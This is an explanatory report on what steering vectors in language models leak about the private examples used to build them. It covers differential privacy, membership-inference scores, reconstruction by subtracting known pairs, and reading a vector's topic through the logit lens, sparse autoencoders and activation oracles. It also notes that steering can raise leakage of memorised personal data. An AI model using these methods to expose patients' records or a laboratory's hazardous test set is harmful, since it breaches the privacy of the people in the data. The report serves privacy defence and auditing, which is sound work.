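# What steering vectors leak about the examples used to derive them

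## Steering vectors, private examples and what an attacker can see

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to push its output in a chosen direction, such as towards refusing dangerous requests or away from flattering the user. This doesn't change the model's weights. Developers usually compute the vector from example prompts and answers, often a few hundred, and afterwards keep or share only the vector. If the examples are confidential, this creates a privacy risk, because someone who has the vector, or who queries a model that uses it, may be able to infer something about them. *PSA* (Goel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) was the first published study of steering with private datasets. *PrivSV* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) then introduced ways to reduce the noise needed to protect the examples. Few other papers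 study the problem directly.

### From activations to a vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. At each layer the model holds one vector of numbers per token, called the token's activation. In GPT-2-XL, an older model, this vector has 1,600 entries. Each layer adds its result to the activation it receives, making the activation a running total. *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) describes it as a token's accumulated representation, with contributions from all earlier layers and from the preceding text. The contribution of the preceding text matters for privacy because it makes the activation at the final token of a patient's case summary depend on the whole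 summary.

To find the direction that corresponds to a behaviour, developers compare activations across contrastive pairs. A contrastive pair is one prompt with a wanted and an unwanted answer. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The researchers ran each question through the model twice, once with the letter of the wanted answer at the end and once with the other letter, and recorded the activation at the letter. Subtracting one activation from the other gives the pair's difference vector. The steering vector is the average of the difference vectors:

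v = (1/n) Σ [h(p, c⁺) − h(p, c⁻)]

Here n is the number of pairs, p a prompt, c⁺ and c⁻ its wanted and unwanted completions, and h(p, c) the activation at the last token of the prompt and completion, read at one chosen layer. To steer, the developer replaces the activation h at that layer with

h + λv

where λ sets the strength. In the notation of Goel and colleagues, λ = 1 pushes the model towards the wanted behaviour and λ = −1 pushes it away. They add a separate vector at each of five middle layers, at every token. Panickssery and colleagues use a single layer, and found the strongest effect around layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Both groups report that large multipliers spoil the text, so a deployed model normally runs within a narrow range of λ.

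The two prompts in such a pair differ by a single letter. Everything they share, including the subject of the question, is meant to cancel in the subtraction, though how completely it does so has to be measured. Other recipes do not aim for this cancellation. La Cava and Tagarelli contrast whole answers to mathematics and coding questions, so the wording of both answers enters the difference. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) does not use pairs. It takes the difference between the average activations of 128 examples in which the response is a refusal and those of 128 examples in which it is compliant. In safety data, the refusals mostly answer harmful requests and the compliant responses mostly answer benign ones, so the two sides differ in subject matter, and the subtraction does not remove that difference.

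In *EPSVec*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) want the vector to carry information about the dataset. They subtract the activations of synthetic texts from those of private texts on the same topic. This cancels the topic and leaves the differences between the private texts and the model's imitation of them, such as style or the mix of subtopics.

### One pair, many pairs, or training

The averaged vector is the simplest kind of steering vector to analyse, but others are also in use. The kinds differ in how much a single example can influence the vector.

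In the extreme case, a steering vector comes from a single pair of prompts, with no averaging. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtained a usable vector by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". If the pair is private, no other examples dilute its contribution to the vector.

Another method replaces the mean with a principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. *Representation Engineering* (2023) applies this to difference vectors. For behaviours such as honesty, it first flips the sign of every second difference so that the vectors vary most along the direction they share. An example's influence on the result then depends on the other examples. One that lies far from them can change the component's direction a lot, while one that agrees with them barely changes it.

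Developers can also train the vector. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start from a vector of zeros and draw four pairs at a time. For each pair, they measure how much the current vector raises the probability of the wanted answer relative to the unsteered model, subtract the same quantity for the unwanted answer, and adjust the vector to widen the gap. At random steps they reverse the vector's sign and reward the opposite behaviour, so that one vector works in both directions. On Llama 2 they went through the persona datasets 20 times. Training therefore fits the vector repeatedly to the full text of the answers, whereas the multiple-choice average uses only one activation from each answer, taken at its letter.

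A single steering vector can hold a sentence of private text. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) optimised a separate vector for each of a set of sentences, using the small version of GPT-2, whose activations have 768 entries. When they added a vector in the middle layers, the model reproduced the target sentence almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. They were trying to store the sentence, which a developer who trains on hundreds of pairs is not, so the result doesn't estimate how much an ordinary vector leaks. However, *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) trains a vector for vision-language models on just one selected example.

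| Variant | Examples in published work | Weight of one example |
|---|---|---|
| Single pair | 1 pair (Turner and colleagues) | all of it |
| Average | 100 pairs (La Cava and Tagarelli); 128 examples on each side (Bodin and colleagues); 290 to 1,000 pairs (Panickssery and colleagues) | 1/n of its difference vector |
| Principal component | typically 5 to 128 (*Representation Engineering*) | no fixed share |
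| Trained | 307 to 700 (Cao and colleagues); 1 (Subramani and colleagues) | no fixed share |

These sets are small by machine learning standards. A large training corpus hides an individual partly through its size, and a set of 300 pairs provides much less of that protection.

### Whose secrets, and which ones

Suppose a hospital wants a model to recommend treatments the way its own doctors do. It builds contrastive pairs from patient records. In each pair, the prompt summarises a case, the wanted answer is the treatment the doctors chose, and the unwanted answer is generic. Goel and colleagues motivate their work with a similar setting, and with a bank that holds customers' transaction records. Ngong, Reza and Near (2026) raise the same concern about medical imaging and personal photographs. In *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, they compress hundreds of demonstrations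 into vectors in activation space.

The hospital has to prevent anyone from learning that a particular person's record was used to derive the vector, or what that record contains. It may not mind outsiders learning that the vector came from cardiology cases. Learning that someone's record was used can do harm even if its contents stay private. If every record comes from an HIV clinic, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record is in the set also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

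A laboratory that tests whether models will help with dangerous work might derive a refusal vector from its test prompts. Researchers already compute such vectors from milder material. The refusal set of Panickssery and colleagues has 408 questions that a model should not answer directly, including one about getting a plagiarised essay past detection software. Cao and colleagues used 320 questions from AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. They got the other half of each pair by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 until it answered such questions helpfully. If a laboratory used the same method with unpublished questions about pathogens, for example, its example set would contain hazardous answers as well as hazardous questions.

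None of those prompts corresponds to an individual person, and the laboratory might not mind if an outsider confirmed that a single question was on the list. It worries about an outsider learning which agents the whole list covers, which steps of a procedure the testers regard as critical, and which subjects they left out, since the gaps would be as useful as the contents to someone who wanted to get past the tests.

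### What the attacker has and wants

An attacker with text access can send prompts to a steered model and read the answers, but cannot see the vector, the layer or the strength λ. Each answer is sampled at random, so the attacker needs many to detect a small shift in the model's behavior. Some services also return the probability of each token, which gives more precise information, but the attack by Goel and colleagues works without it.

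An attacker with vector access has the vector v and a copy of the open model for which the developer computed it. Anyone who downloads a published vector can have this access. The attacker can run a guessed example through the model, compute its difference vector and compare that with v, as often as they like and without leaving a trace in the owner's logs. They can also steer their own copy of the model, including at strengths no deployed service would use, so they can learn anything that could be learned from a steered model's answers.

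With either kind of access, the attacker may have any of three goals. In membership inference, the attacker already holds a candidate, such as a patient's record, and wants to know whether it was among the examples. In dataset-level inference, the attacker wants to learn a property of the whole set, such as its topic, its format or the proportions of its parts, and needs no candidate. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover all or part of an example's text. The hospital worries mainly about membership inference and reconstruction, while the laboratory worries mainly about dataset-level inference and, because its answers are themselves hazardous, reconstruction.

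### Error rates and differential privacy

In membership inference, the attacker decides whether an example is a member, and can be wrong in two ways. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker declares to be members. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of members that the attacker misses. An attacker who ignores the evidence and says yes at random 20% of the time has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 80%. The two rates always add up to 100% for blind guessing, so an attack is better than guessing only to the extent that it brings their sum below 100%.

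False positives matter more than false negatives when few of the people tested are in the example set. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 former patients, 20 of whom are in the set, with an attack that errs 5% of the time in each direction. The attack finds 19 of the 20 but also flags 49 of the other 980, so only 28% of the people it flags are in the set. To expose a particular patient with any confidence at these odds, the attacker needs a false positive rate far below 5%.

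Differential privacy (DP) limits both rates at once. It is a property of the procedure that turns examples into a vector, and the procedure has to involve chance. Goel and colleagues and Banayeeanzade and colleagues use the same standard definition. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two example sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any collection Q of possible outputs,

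Pr[A(D) ∈ Q] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ Q] + δ

Replacing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Lower values of ε and δ mean stronger protection.

The translation into error rates takes one step. Let D contain the candidate record and let D′ have some other record in its place. Let Q be all the vectors at which the attacker would say yes. The probability on the left is then 1 − FNR, and the probability on the right is FPR. Swapping the two sets and looking at the vectors where the attacker says no gives a second inequality. Together:

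FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ

Goel and colleagues use this relation in reverse to compute an ε from the error rates that an attack achieved. The figures below were calculated for this report from the two inequalities, with δ set to zero.

| ε | Lowest error rate, if both rates are equal | Most members found at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2.7% |
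| 2 | 11.9% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 54.6% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The privacy guarantee gives substantial protection at ε = 1, but at ε = 6 it is too weak to rule out a nearly perfect attack. That does not mean anyone knows how to carry out such an attack.

The limits hold even if the attacker knows every other record in the set. They also hold for any number of queries to the steered model, because computation on a protected vector cannot weaken the guarantee. A plain average has no such protection, because the same examples always produce the same vector. If swapping one pair changes that vector at all, some choice of Q breaks the inequality for every finite ε. Goel and colleagues therefore list ε as infinite for ordinary averaging, and add random noise to make it finite.

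The definition protects each record separately, so if one patient supplied five of the pairs, the guarantee for that patient weakens from ε to 5ε when δ is zero. An owner who wants to protect people has to treat all of a person's pairs as one record. The definition also compares only sets that are nearly identical. If all 400 of the laboratory's prompts concern one pathogen, replacing one leaves 399 on the same subject, so a procedure can satisfy the definition comfortably while its vector still indicates the pathogen. Banayeeanzade and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since their private vectors are "designed to retain dataset-level information" while hiding each record. That suits the hospital but doesn't address the laboratory's main worry.

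### The vector's examples and the model's memory

A steered model can produce private text that was never among the vector's examples, because its weights store text memorized during training. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) derives steering directions solely from text that the model itself generated, and uses them to make the model emit more personally identifiable information (PII), such as names and addresses. No private examples go into those directions, so the personal data comes from the weights, and steering only makes the model more likely to output it.

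Membership can also refer to either source. Bodin and colleagues use membership inference to estimate which examples a model's weights were fine-tuned on, then build a steering vector from the likely ones. Their membership scores largely agreed with one another on a model that had trained on some of the candidate data, but disagreed on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a negative control with no known overlap with that data. The two sources can coincide in this method, because the vector is built from what is likely the model's own fine-tuning data, which the weights may already have memorized.

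The basic control is the unsteered model, run on the same prompts with λ = 0 so that the vector has no effect on the output. When Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. The difference is the effect of steering. A privacy test needs the same comparison, because a patient's name appearing equally often with and without the vector is no evidence that the vector leaks the name.

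An increase in leakage over the unsteered model is harder to interpret, because a vector can also cause one by making the model recall its training data. To trace the increase to a particular example, a tester has to compare two vectors, one derived from a set that contains the example and one from a set with another example in its place. Using a fictitious example also helps. Goel and colleagues planted canaries, which were invented place names that the model could not have memorized in training.

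## How much of one example remains in an average

Subtraction within each pair and averaging over all pairs both remove some information about an individual example, but neither removes all of it.

### What the subtraction cancels

Suppose an activation were simply the sum of a part that depends on the prompt and a part that depends on the answer. Both halves of a pair have the same prompt, so its part would vanish in the subtraction. Real activations also have a part that depends on the two together, because the model interprets an answer in the light of the prompt. Write this as

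h(p, c) = a(p) + b(c) + i(p, c)

The difference vector is then

d = [b(c⁺) − b(c⁻)] + [i(p, c⁺) − i(p, c⁻)]

The term a(p) is gone, but the prompt still affects the second bracket. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a multiple-choice question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The vector is meant to make the model short-sighted, so the wanted answer is the letter for the 10 dollars. In another question the same letter stands for a different choice, so the activation at that letter also differs.

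Difference vectors vary much more than they would if only the letters mattered, since every pair in which B is the wanted letter would then have the same vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared individual difference vectors with their average for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The individual vectors pointed in much the same direction as the average for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, but they were widely dispersed for the hardest, and some were at right angles to the average. Subtraction therefore leaves some of the prompt's influence in the difference vector, and how much depends on the dataset.

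Private content that appears in only one half of a pair does not cancel in the subtraction. In the hospital's pairs, that content is the treatment the doctors chose. The difference vector contains the effect of that treatment on the final activation, minus the effect of the generic advice.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Pairing can cancel shared features, but systematic differences in topic, style, formatting or length may remain. To test the effect of an unmatched topic, they built example sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic cluster. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with that topic's direction (1 would mean they point the same way). They subtracted a mean over all their classes of examples instead of using matched pairs, so the figure is closer to a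 worst case than to what carefully matched pairs would give.

### A test for one candidate

Each difference vector has a weight of 1/n in an average over n pairs, so replacing one pair in 1,000 moves the steering vector by a thousandth of the distance between the old difference vector and the new one. This hardly matters for steering. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied widely, but those from 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another.

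A vector derived from 500 examples still depends on which examples were used. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are about 8 degrees apart, and the difference between them is spread over thousands of entries. An attacker who knows what pattern to look for can add up the evidence from all of these entries.

Such an attacker starts with the steering vector v and the candidate's own difference vector z. Now treat the n difference vectors behind v as independent draws from a population with mean μ and covariance Σ. The covariance is a table of how much each entry varies from example to example, and of which entries vary together. The gap v − μ is the chance deviation of this particular set from the population, and if the candidate is in the set, it has pulled v slightly towards itself. The attacker measures that pull with the score

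s = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

This is the overlap between the candidate's deviation and the average's deviation. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which examples vary a lot, because a deviation there is weak evidence.

For a non-member, v has no connection with z. The score averages zero and has a standard deviation of m/√n, where

m² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here m is the candidate's Mahalanobis distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A one-unit deviation adds much more to m in a direction where examples typically vary by a tenth of a unit than in one where they vary by ten units. The measure also corrects for correlations between entries, which avoids counting the same peculiarity twice.

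For a member, v − μ contains the term (z − μ)/n, which raises the average score from zero to m²/n. The other n − 1 examples still supply almost the same random spread. Dividing the shift by the spread gives the separation between members and non-members in standard deviations:

(m²/n) / (m/√n) = m/√n

If the attacker says yes whenever the score exceeds the midpoint, m²/(2n), both error rates equal Φ(−m/(2√n)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* (Azize and Basu, 2024) derives the same score from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the published average if the candidate is in the set divided by its probability if not. At a false positive rate of α, a threshold on this score finds a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + m/√n) of the members, and no other test finds more. The proof assumes that the entries vary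 independently and that n and the number of entries are both large.

For a typical candidate, m² grows by about 1 for each independent direction the test can use, so with k directions m is about √k and the separation is about √(k/n). Each direction provides very little evidence, but the shift grows in proportion to k while the noise grows only as √k. The figures below are calculated from these formulas for this report, not measured.

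| Usable directions k | Pairs n | Separation | Each error rate at the midpoint | Members found at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 16% | 38% |
| 4,096 | 290 | 3.8 | 3% | 92% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.45 | 41% | 3% |
| 200 | 290 | 0.83 | 34% | 7% |
| 200 | 20 | 3.2 | 6% | 80% |

For the set sizes Goel and colleagues used, 290 to 1,000 pairs, the formula implies that the attack ranges from nearly useless to very good, depending on k. With 20 pairs, it works well even if k is only 200.

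### How many directions the test can use

An activation in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 4,096 entries. With exact arithmetic and a known covariance, all 4,096 directions would count equally, even those in which the examples barely differ, because Σ⁻¹ scales up small variations to match large ones. In practice, rounding the published vector to a few digits hides the smallest variations.

Azize and Basu's result for noisy averages shows how much this weakens the attack. Suppose that examples have variance σ² in some direction, and that the published average has an extra random error of variance γ²/n there. That direction then counts as σ²/(σ² + γ²) of a full direction, and k is the sum of these fractions. Rounding error is not truly random, but the same formula gives a reasonable estimate. A direction stops being useful to the attacker once the rounding error in v is large compared with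 σ/√n, the standard deviation of the average.

The number of reference examples an attacker has also limits k. The attacker needs examples from the same population to estimate Σ, and N examples vary in at most N − 1 directions. With 201 comparable patient records, an attacker can use at most 200 directions, however many entries the vector has.

An attacker who can't estimate Σ may leave it out and use the plain overlap (z − μ)ᵀ(v − μ). A short calculation shows that the typical separation is again √(k/n), but with

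k = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. This k equals the full number of directions only if all the variances are the same. If one direction holds half of the total variance, k cannot exceed 4. Multiple-choice pairs may well have such a dominant direction, since the wanted letter is A in some questions and B in others. An attacker can subtract the letter effect before scoring, but has to know that it is there.

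There appears to be no published figure for k in contrastive pairs. The closest analysis is in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which breaks a set of centred difference vectors into principal directions and weights each by its share of the variance. Its difference vectors compare a fine-tuned model with its base model on the same prompt, so they would not give k for pairs of answers. Share of variance is also the wrong measure for the covariance-weighted test, which can use a direction with a tiny share unless rounding has obscured it. The 200 in the table is therefore an illustrative value, and 4,096 is an upper bound for a vector at a single layer.

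Goel and colleagues steer at five layers, and publishing all five vectors would raise the ceiling to 20,480. The real gain would be much smaller, because each layer adds to the activations from the layer before, so activations at neighbouring layers overlap heavily.

### Tracing people in published averages

Geneticists encountered this problem well before anyone steered a language model. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that the average frequencies of genetic variants in a group can reveal individuals in it. Until then, many disease studies had published these averages for their patients, partly on the assumption that averages conceal individuals.

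The researchers mixed the DNA of known people and measured the mixture on chips that read about half a million single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are positions in the genome where people commonly differ. To test whether a person was in the mixture, they calculated how far the person's genotype at each position was from the frequency in a reference population and how far it was from the frequency in the mixture. A contributor's DNA shifts the mixture's frequencies towards their genotype, so the first distance is slightly larger than the second on average. The test sums this difference over all positions.

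In the mixtures of more than 40 people, the test identified every contributor and produced no false positives. Some of these people supplied only about 0.1% of the DNA. Using 50,000 positions separated the groups just as well as using all of them. The formula above agrees with this: 50,000 independent directions and 1,000 equal contributors give a separation of √50, or about 7. (Nearby positions are correlated, so the true figure would be lower.)

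The result surprised geneticists. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by tightly restricting access to such frequencies, according to *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2015). The paper examines whether the attack still works if the published averages are inaccurate, either because of measurement error or because the owner distorted them on purpose. The attacker has the candidate's data, the distorted averages and the data of one other person from the same population. The attacker computes the overlap of each person's data with the averages, and declares the candidate a member if the candidate's overlap is larger by more than a set margin.

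The attack works against any distortion that keeps the averages roughly accurate, but it then needs many more attributes. Dwork and colleagues put the requirement at about n² attributes for n people, which guarantees only that the attack traces at least one member. With exact averages and a reference group about as large as the dataset, roughly n attributes are enough, which matches √(k/n) reaching 1 when k equals n. Dwork and colleagues concluded that "aggregation should not be assumed to provide privacy on its own". For a steering vector with 4,096 entries, the attack would work on a set of about 64 examples under the n² requirement, ignoring constants, and on a set of thousands with exact averages.

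*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern proof for data that, like activations, consist of continuous numbers. It assumes that every entry has a variance of 1 and that there are more entries (d) than examples (n). If a published estimate of the mean has a typical error per entry well below √d/n, an attack can then identify at least one member while rarely accusing a non-member, no matter how the owner produced the estimate.

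The reason is that the owner does not know the population mean μ either. The sample average deviates from μ in a random direction, and without knowing that direction the owner can't reliably move the published estimate away from it. Swapping the plain average for a median or a trimmed mean is therefore no defence if the substitute is just as accurate. The argument has a gap when applied to steering, because the theorem concerns estimates that are accurate across all entries taken together. A steering vector only has to change the model's behaviour, and it might do that while being wrong in most directions.

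### Why unusual examples are the most exposed

The separation m/√n depends on the candidate only through m, so a few examples may be detectable from a vector even when most are not. At k = 200 and n = 1,000, the test finds 3% of typical members at a false positive rate of 1%. For members three times as far from the mean, it finds 16% at the same false positive rate. If the hospital's set consists mostly of routine heart cases, the patient with a rare inherited disorder is the easiest to find, and quite possibly the one who would be harmed most by being identified.

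Azize and Basu checked this dependence in a simulation with 1,000 records of 5,000 binary attributes each. The easiest target had the less common value of every attribute, and the hardest had the more common value. The scores with and without the target were much further apart for the easiest target than for the hardest, and the measured detection rates followed the formula closely. However, the simulated data satisfied the formula's assumptions, including independence between attributes, and activations do not.

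Under a normal distribution with 200 independent directions, nearly every example would lie within about 15% of the typical distance, and no outlier would turn up at three times that distance. Such outliers exist only if the real distribution has heavier tails. Experience with trained models suggests that some targets can be much easier to detect than others. Gaucher and colleagues recount that researchers auditing private training in 2020 found that detectability varied "wildly" from one person to another. This led auditors to test with canaries designed to be easy to detect, because a test on random members would understate the risk to the most exposed ones.

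Repetition has a similar effect. If a patient supplied five nearly identical pairs, their shared pattern has a weight of 5/n in the average, and the separation is about five times as large. For k = 200 and n = 1,000, the separation rises from 0.45 to 2.2, and each error rate falls from 41% to 13%.

### What the attacker has to know

The calculation assumes the attacker has the exact text of the candidate, including both answers, and the exact template in which the developer presented it to the model. An attacker who knows a patient's history but not the hospital's wording would compute a somewhat different vector. Azize and Basu found that this error multiplies the separation by |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the attacker's vector and the true one, after allowing for the covariance. With 20 pairs and k = 200, a cosine of 0.5 would halve the separation and raise each error rate from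 6% to 21%.

Homer and colleagues observed the same effect in families. In mixtures of two people, relatives of a contributor scored about midway between contributors and strangers, and the test flagged some parents whose child was in the mixture. Paraphrases and near-duplicates should behave like relatives. This helps an attacker who has only an approximate copy of a record, but a high score can also come from a similar record that belongs to someone else.

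Errors in the template may weaken a test more than errors in wording. Braun and colleagues derived vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats. The formats differed in whether they filled in the answer letter, began with an instruction, or included five worked examples before the question. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. These are ordinary cosines between averages, so they don't convert directly into a loss of separation, but a test with the wrong format would probably fail at the low end of this range.

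The attacker also needs good estimates of μ and Σ. If Σ is known and μ is estimated from N reference examples, the error in that estimate divides the separation by about √(1 + n/N). If the attacker has as many reference examples as the developer had pairs (N = n), the separation in the first row of the table falls from 2.0 to 1.4, and each error rate rises from 16% to 24%.

An unknown covariance is a bigger obstacle. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) proved that for normally distributed data, the attacker needs at least on the order of n reference examples to reliably do better than guessing, and up to the order of n² if the published average is noisy. The obvious method is to estimate the whole covariance matrix, which takes about as many reference examples as the vector has entries. For Llama 2 that means 4,096 or more,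 each from the same kind of source as the private set. Another hospital might have that many comparable cases, but a curious neighbour would not.

Using reference examples from the wrong population harms the attack more than having too few. If the attacker's μ comes from general medical questions and the private set is all cardiology, then v − μ mostly points towards cardiology, and any cardiology case gets a high score whether or not the hospital used it. For the same reason, Homer and colleagues had to match the ancestry of their reference population to the mixture's.

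Some attackers know much more than the test assumes. The random spread in the score comes entirely from the other examples, so an attacker who has all of them can remove it. This attacker can multiply v by n and subtract the n − 1 known difference vectors to recover the last one, exact up to rounding. An ordinary average therefore gives no protection against them, even where the table's error rates look reassuring.

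In a less extreme case, the laboratory picks 300 pairs from a public list of 1,000 and wants to keep its selection secret. An attacker can compute all 1,000 difference vectors and solve for the weights that combine them into v. This gives 4,096 equations, one for each entry, in 1,000 unknown weights. If no difference vector on the list is a combination of the others, the only solution gives each selected pair a weight of 1/300 and the rest zero. The attacker needs neither μ nor Σ for this. Rounding would make the recovered weights less accurate if some difference vectors were nearly combinations of others, and the size of the error again depends on the number of usable directions. The method follows from linear algebra, but nobody seems to have tried it on a steering vector.

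Nobody appears to have published a membership test on a real steering vector either. The attack by Goel and colleagues uses generated text instead. The experiment would need few resources. The public multiple-choice sets that Braun and colleagues used have 1,000 questions per behaviour. A researcher could derive a vector from 290 of them, use another 600 to estimate μ and Σ, and compare the scores of the 290 with those of the remaining 110. With 600 reference questions, the test could use at most 599 directions, for which the formula predicts a separation of at most about 1.4 and error rates of at least 24%. A much smaller separation would mean that few of those directions are usable, or that 600 questions are too few to estimate the covariance.

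## What a vector reveals about the example set as a whole

Someone who has a steering vector but no candidate example to test can still learn about the example set, because averaging preserves whatever the examples have in common. Suppose each difference vector is a shared part t plus an individual part eᵢ, and that the individual parts average zero over the population. Then

v = t + (1/n) Σ eᵢ

When n examples are averaged, the parts specific to each example mostly cancel, shrinking in proportion to 1/√n, while the part they share keeps its full size. A larger set therefore makes single examples harder to recover from the vector but their common properties easier to identify.

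In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that averaging activations over neighbouring tokens of a text made some information harder to recover and other information easier. A secret word that was legible mainly at the start of a reply became harder to recover as they averaged over more tokens. Signs that the model was inventing facts ran through whole passages and became easier to detect until the average extended beyond the passage.

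The shared part of a steering vector encodes the behaviour the developer wanted. It may also encode the subject, format or make-up of the data, and a recipient can look for these in several ways.

### Projecting the vector onto the vocabulary

A language model picks its next token by comparing the final activation with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The recipient can make the same comparison with the steering vector, using a method called the logit lens. They pass the steering vector through the model's final normalisation step, take its dot product with every token's stored vector, and sort the tokens by the result. The steering vector most directly promotes the tokens at the top and suppresses those at the bottom. The method requires only the open model, without any training.

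The ranking can expose the format of the data. *Label-free steering* (2026) describes a vector trained on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, with answers in a LaTeX box. It reports that the top token at the final layer was the digit 0, alongside other digits, multiple-choice letters and a backslash, the characters that make up such answers. A vector trained on the same benchmark with written-out reasoning did not show this pattern.

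A vector can also reveal the subject of its examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) took a vector from a model fine-tuned to behave safely, and many of the vector's top ten tokens were words for caution in English and other languages. Because that vector came from fine-tuning, the result doesn't establish that vectors derived from contrastive pairs reveal their subject as clearly.

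Reading a vector at a single layer can give a misleading picture of the example set. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained vectors on school mathematics problems. The vector at layer 17 matched words about checking and validating results, but the one at layer 2 matched programming terms. *SV-Detect* (2026) warns that readings at any single layer are noisy, and relies only on patterns that recur across layers. A developer who publishes vectors for five layers, the number Goel and colleagues use, would let others make that comparison.

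A token ranking with no pattern is only weak evidence that the vector reveals nothing. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) derived vectors for 12 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or past tenses, by subtracting activations for prompts without examples from activations for prompts with worked examples. Vectors that made the model perform a task with over 90% accuracy still gave incoherent lists of tokens. But *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a logit-lens measure predicted well which concepts could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The two results are compatible if concept vectors act largely by promoting particular words, while task vectors trigger a computation in later layers. A vector for a hazardous subject is more like a concept vector.

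### Splitting it into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features in the dictionary correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers have published SAEs for several open models. It seems natural to run a steering vector through an SAE and look up the strongest features.

Decomposing a steering vector with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't work well. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tried it with a vector from 340 contrastive pairs about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They also fed the SAE a vector of zeros. Four of the top five features were the same for both vectors, and the strongest had a value of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros.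 An SAE adds a constant to each feature to offset components present in nearly every activation. Subtraction within the pairs has already removed those components from the steering vector, so the constants dominate the result. Scaling the vector up does not restore the missing components.

The SAE also discards the vector's negative feature weights. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the unwanted kind. Their true weight in the steering vector is negative, but an SAE can only assign a feature zero or a positive number.

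An owner can avoid both problems by running the SAE on each activation before subtracting. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a new SAE with just 16 features on difference vectors from individual tokens. Both methods require the private examples. A recipient who has only the average can fit it directly as a combination of the dictionary's features, which avoids the constants. But some features point in nearly opposite directions, so a negative amount of one looks much like a positive amount of another.

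### Asking a model to describe it

Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). Given only activations, the model had to answer questions about a hidden system prompt, classify a text, or predict the words next to it. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on an H100 chip. To read a vector, the recipient writes a prompt with a placeholder token and a question, then adds the vector to the placeholder's activation at an early layer. The oracle then answers the question.

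Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on the differences between an original model's activations and those of each of six fine-tuned copies on the same text. Each copy was trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. The oracle's answers scored 2 out of 5 on average, the grade for identifying the domain. The oracles are not trained to express uncertainty and often guess wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the oracles' main faults.

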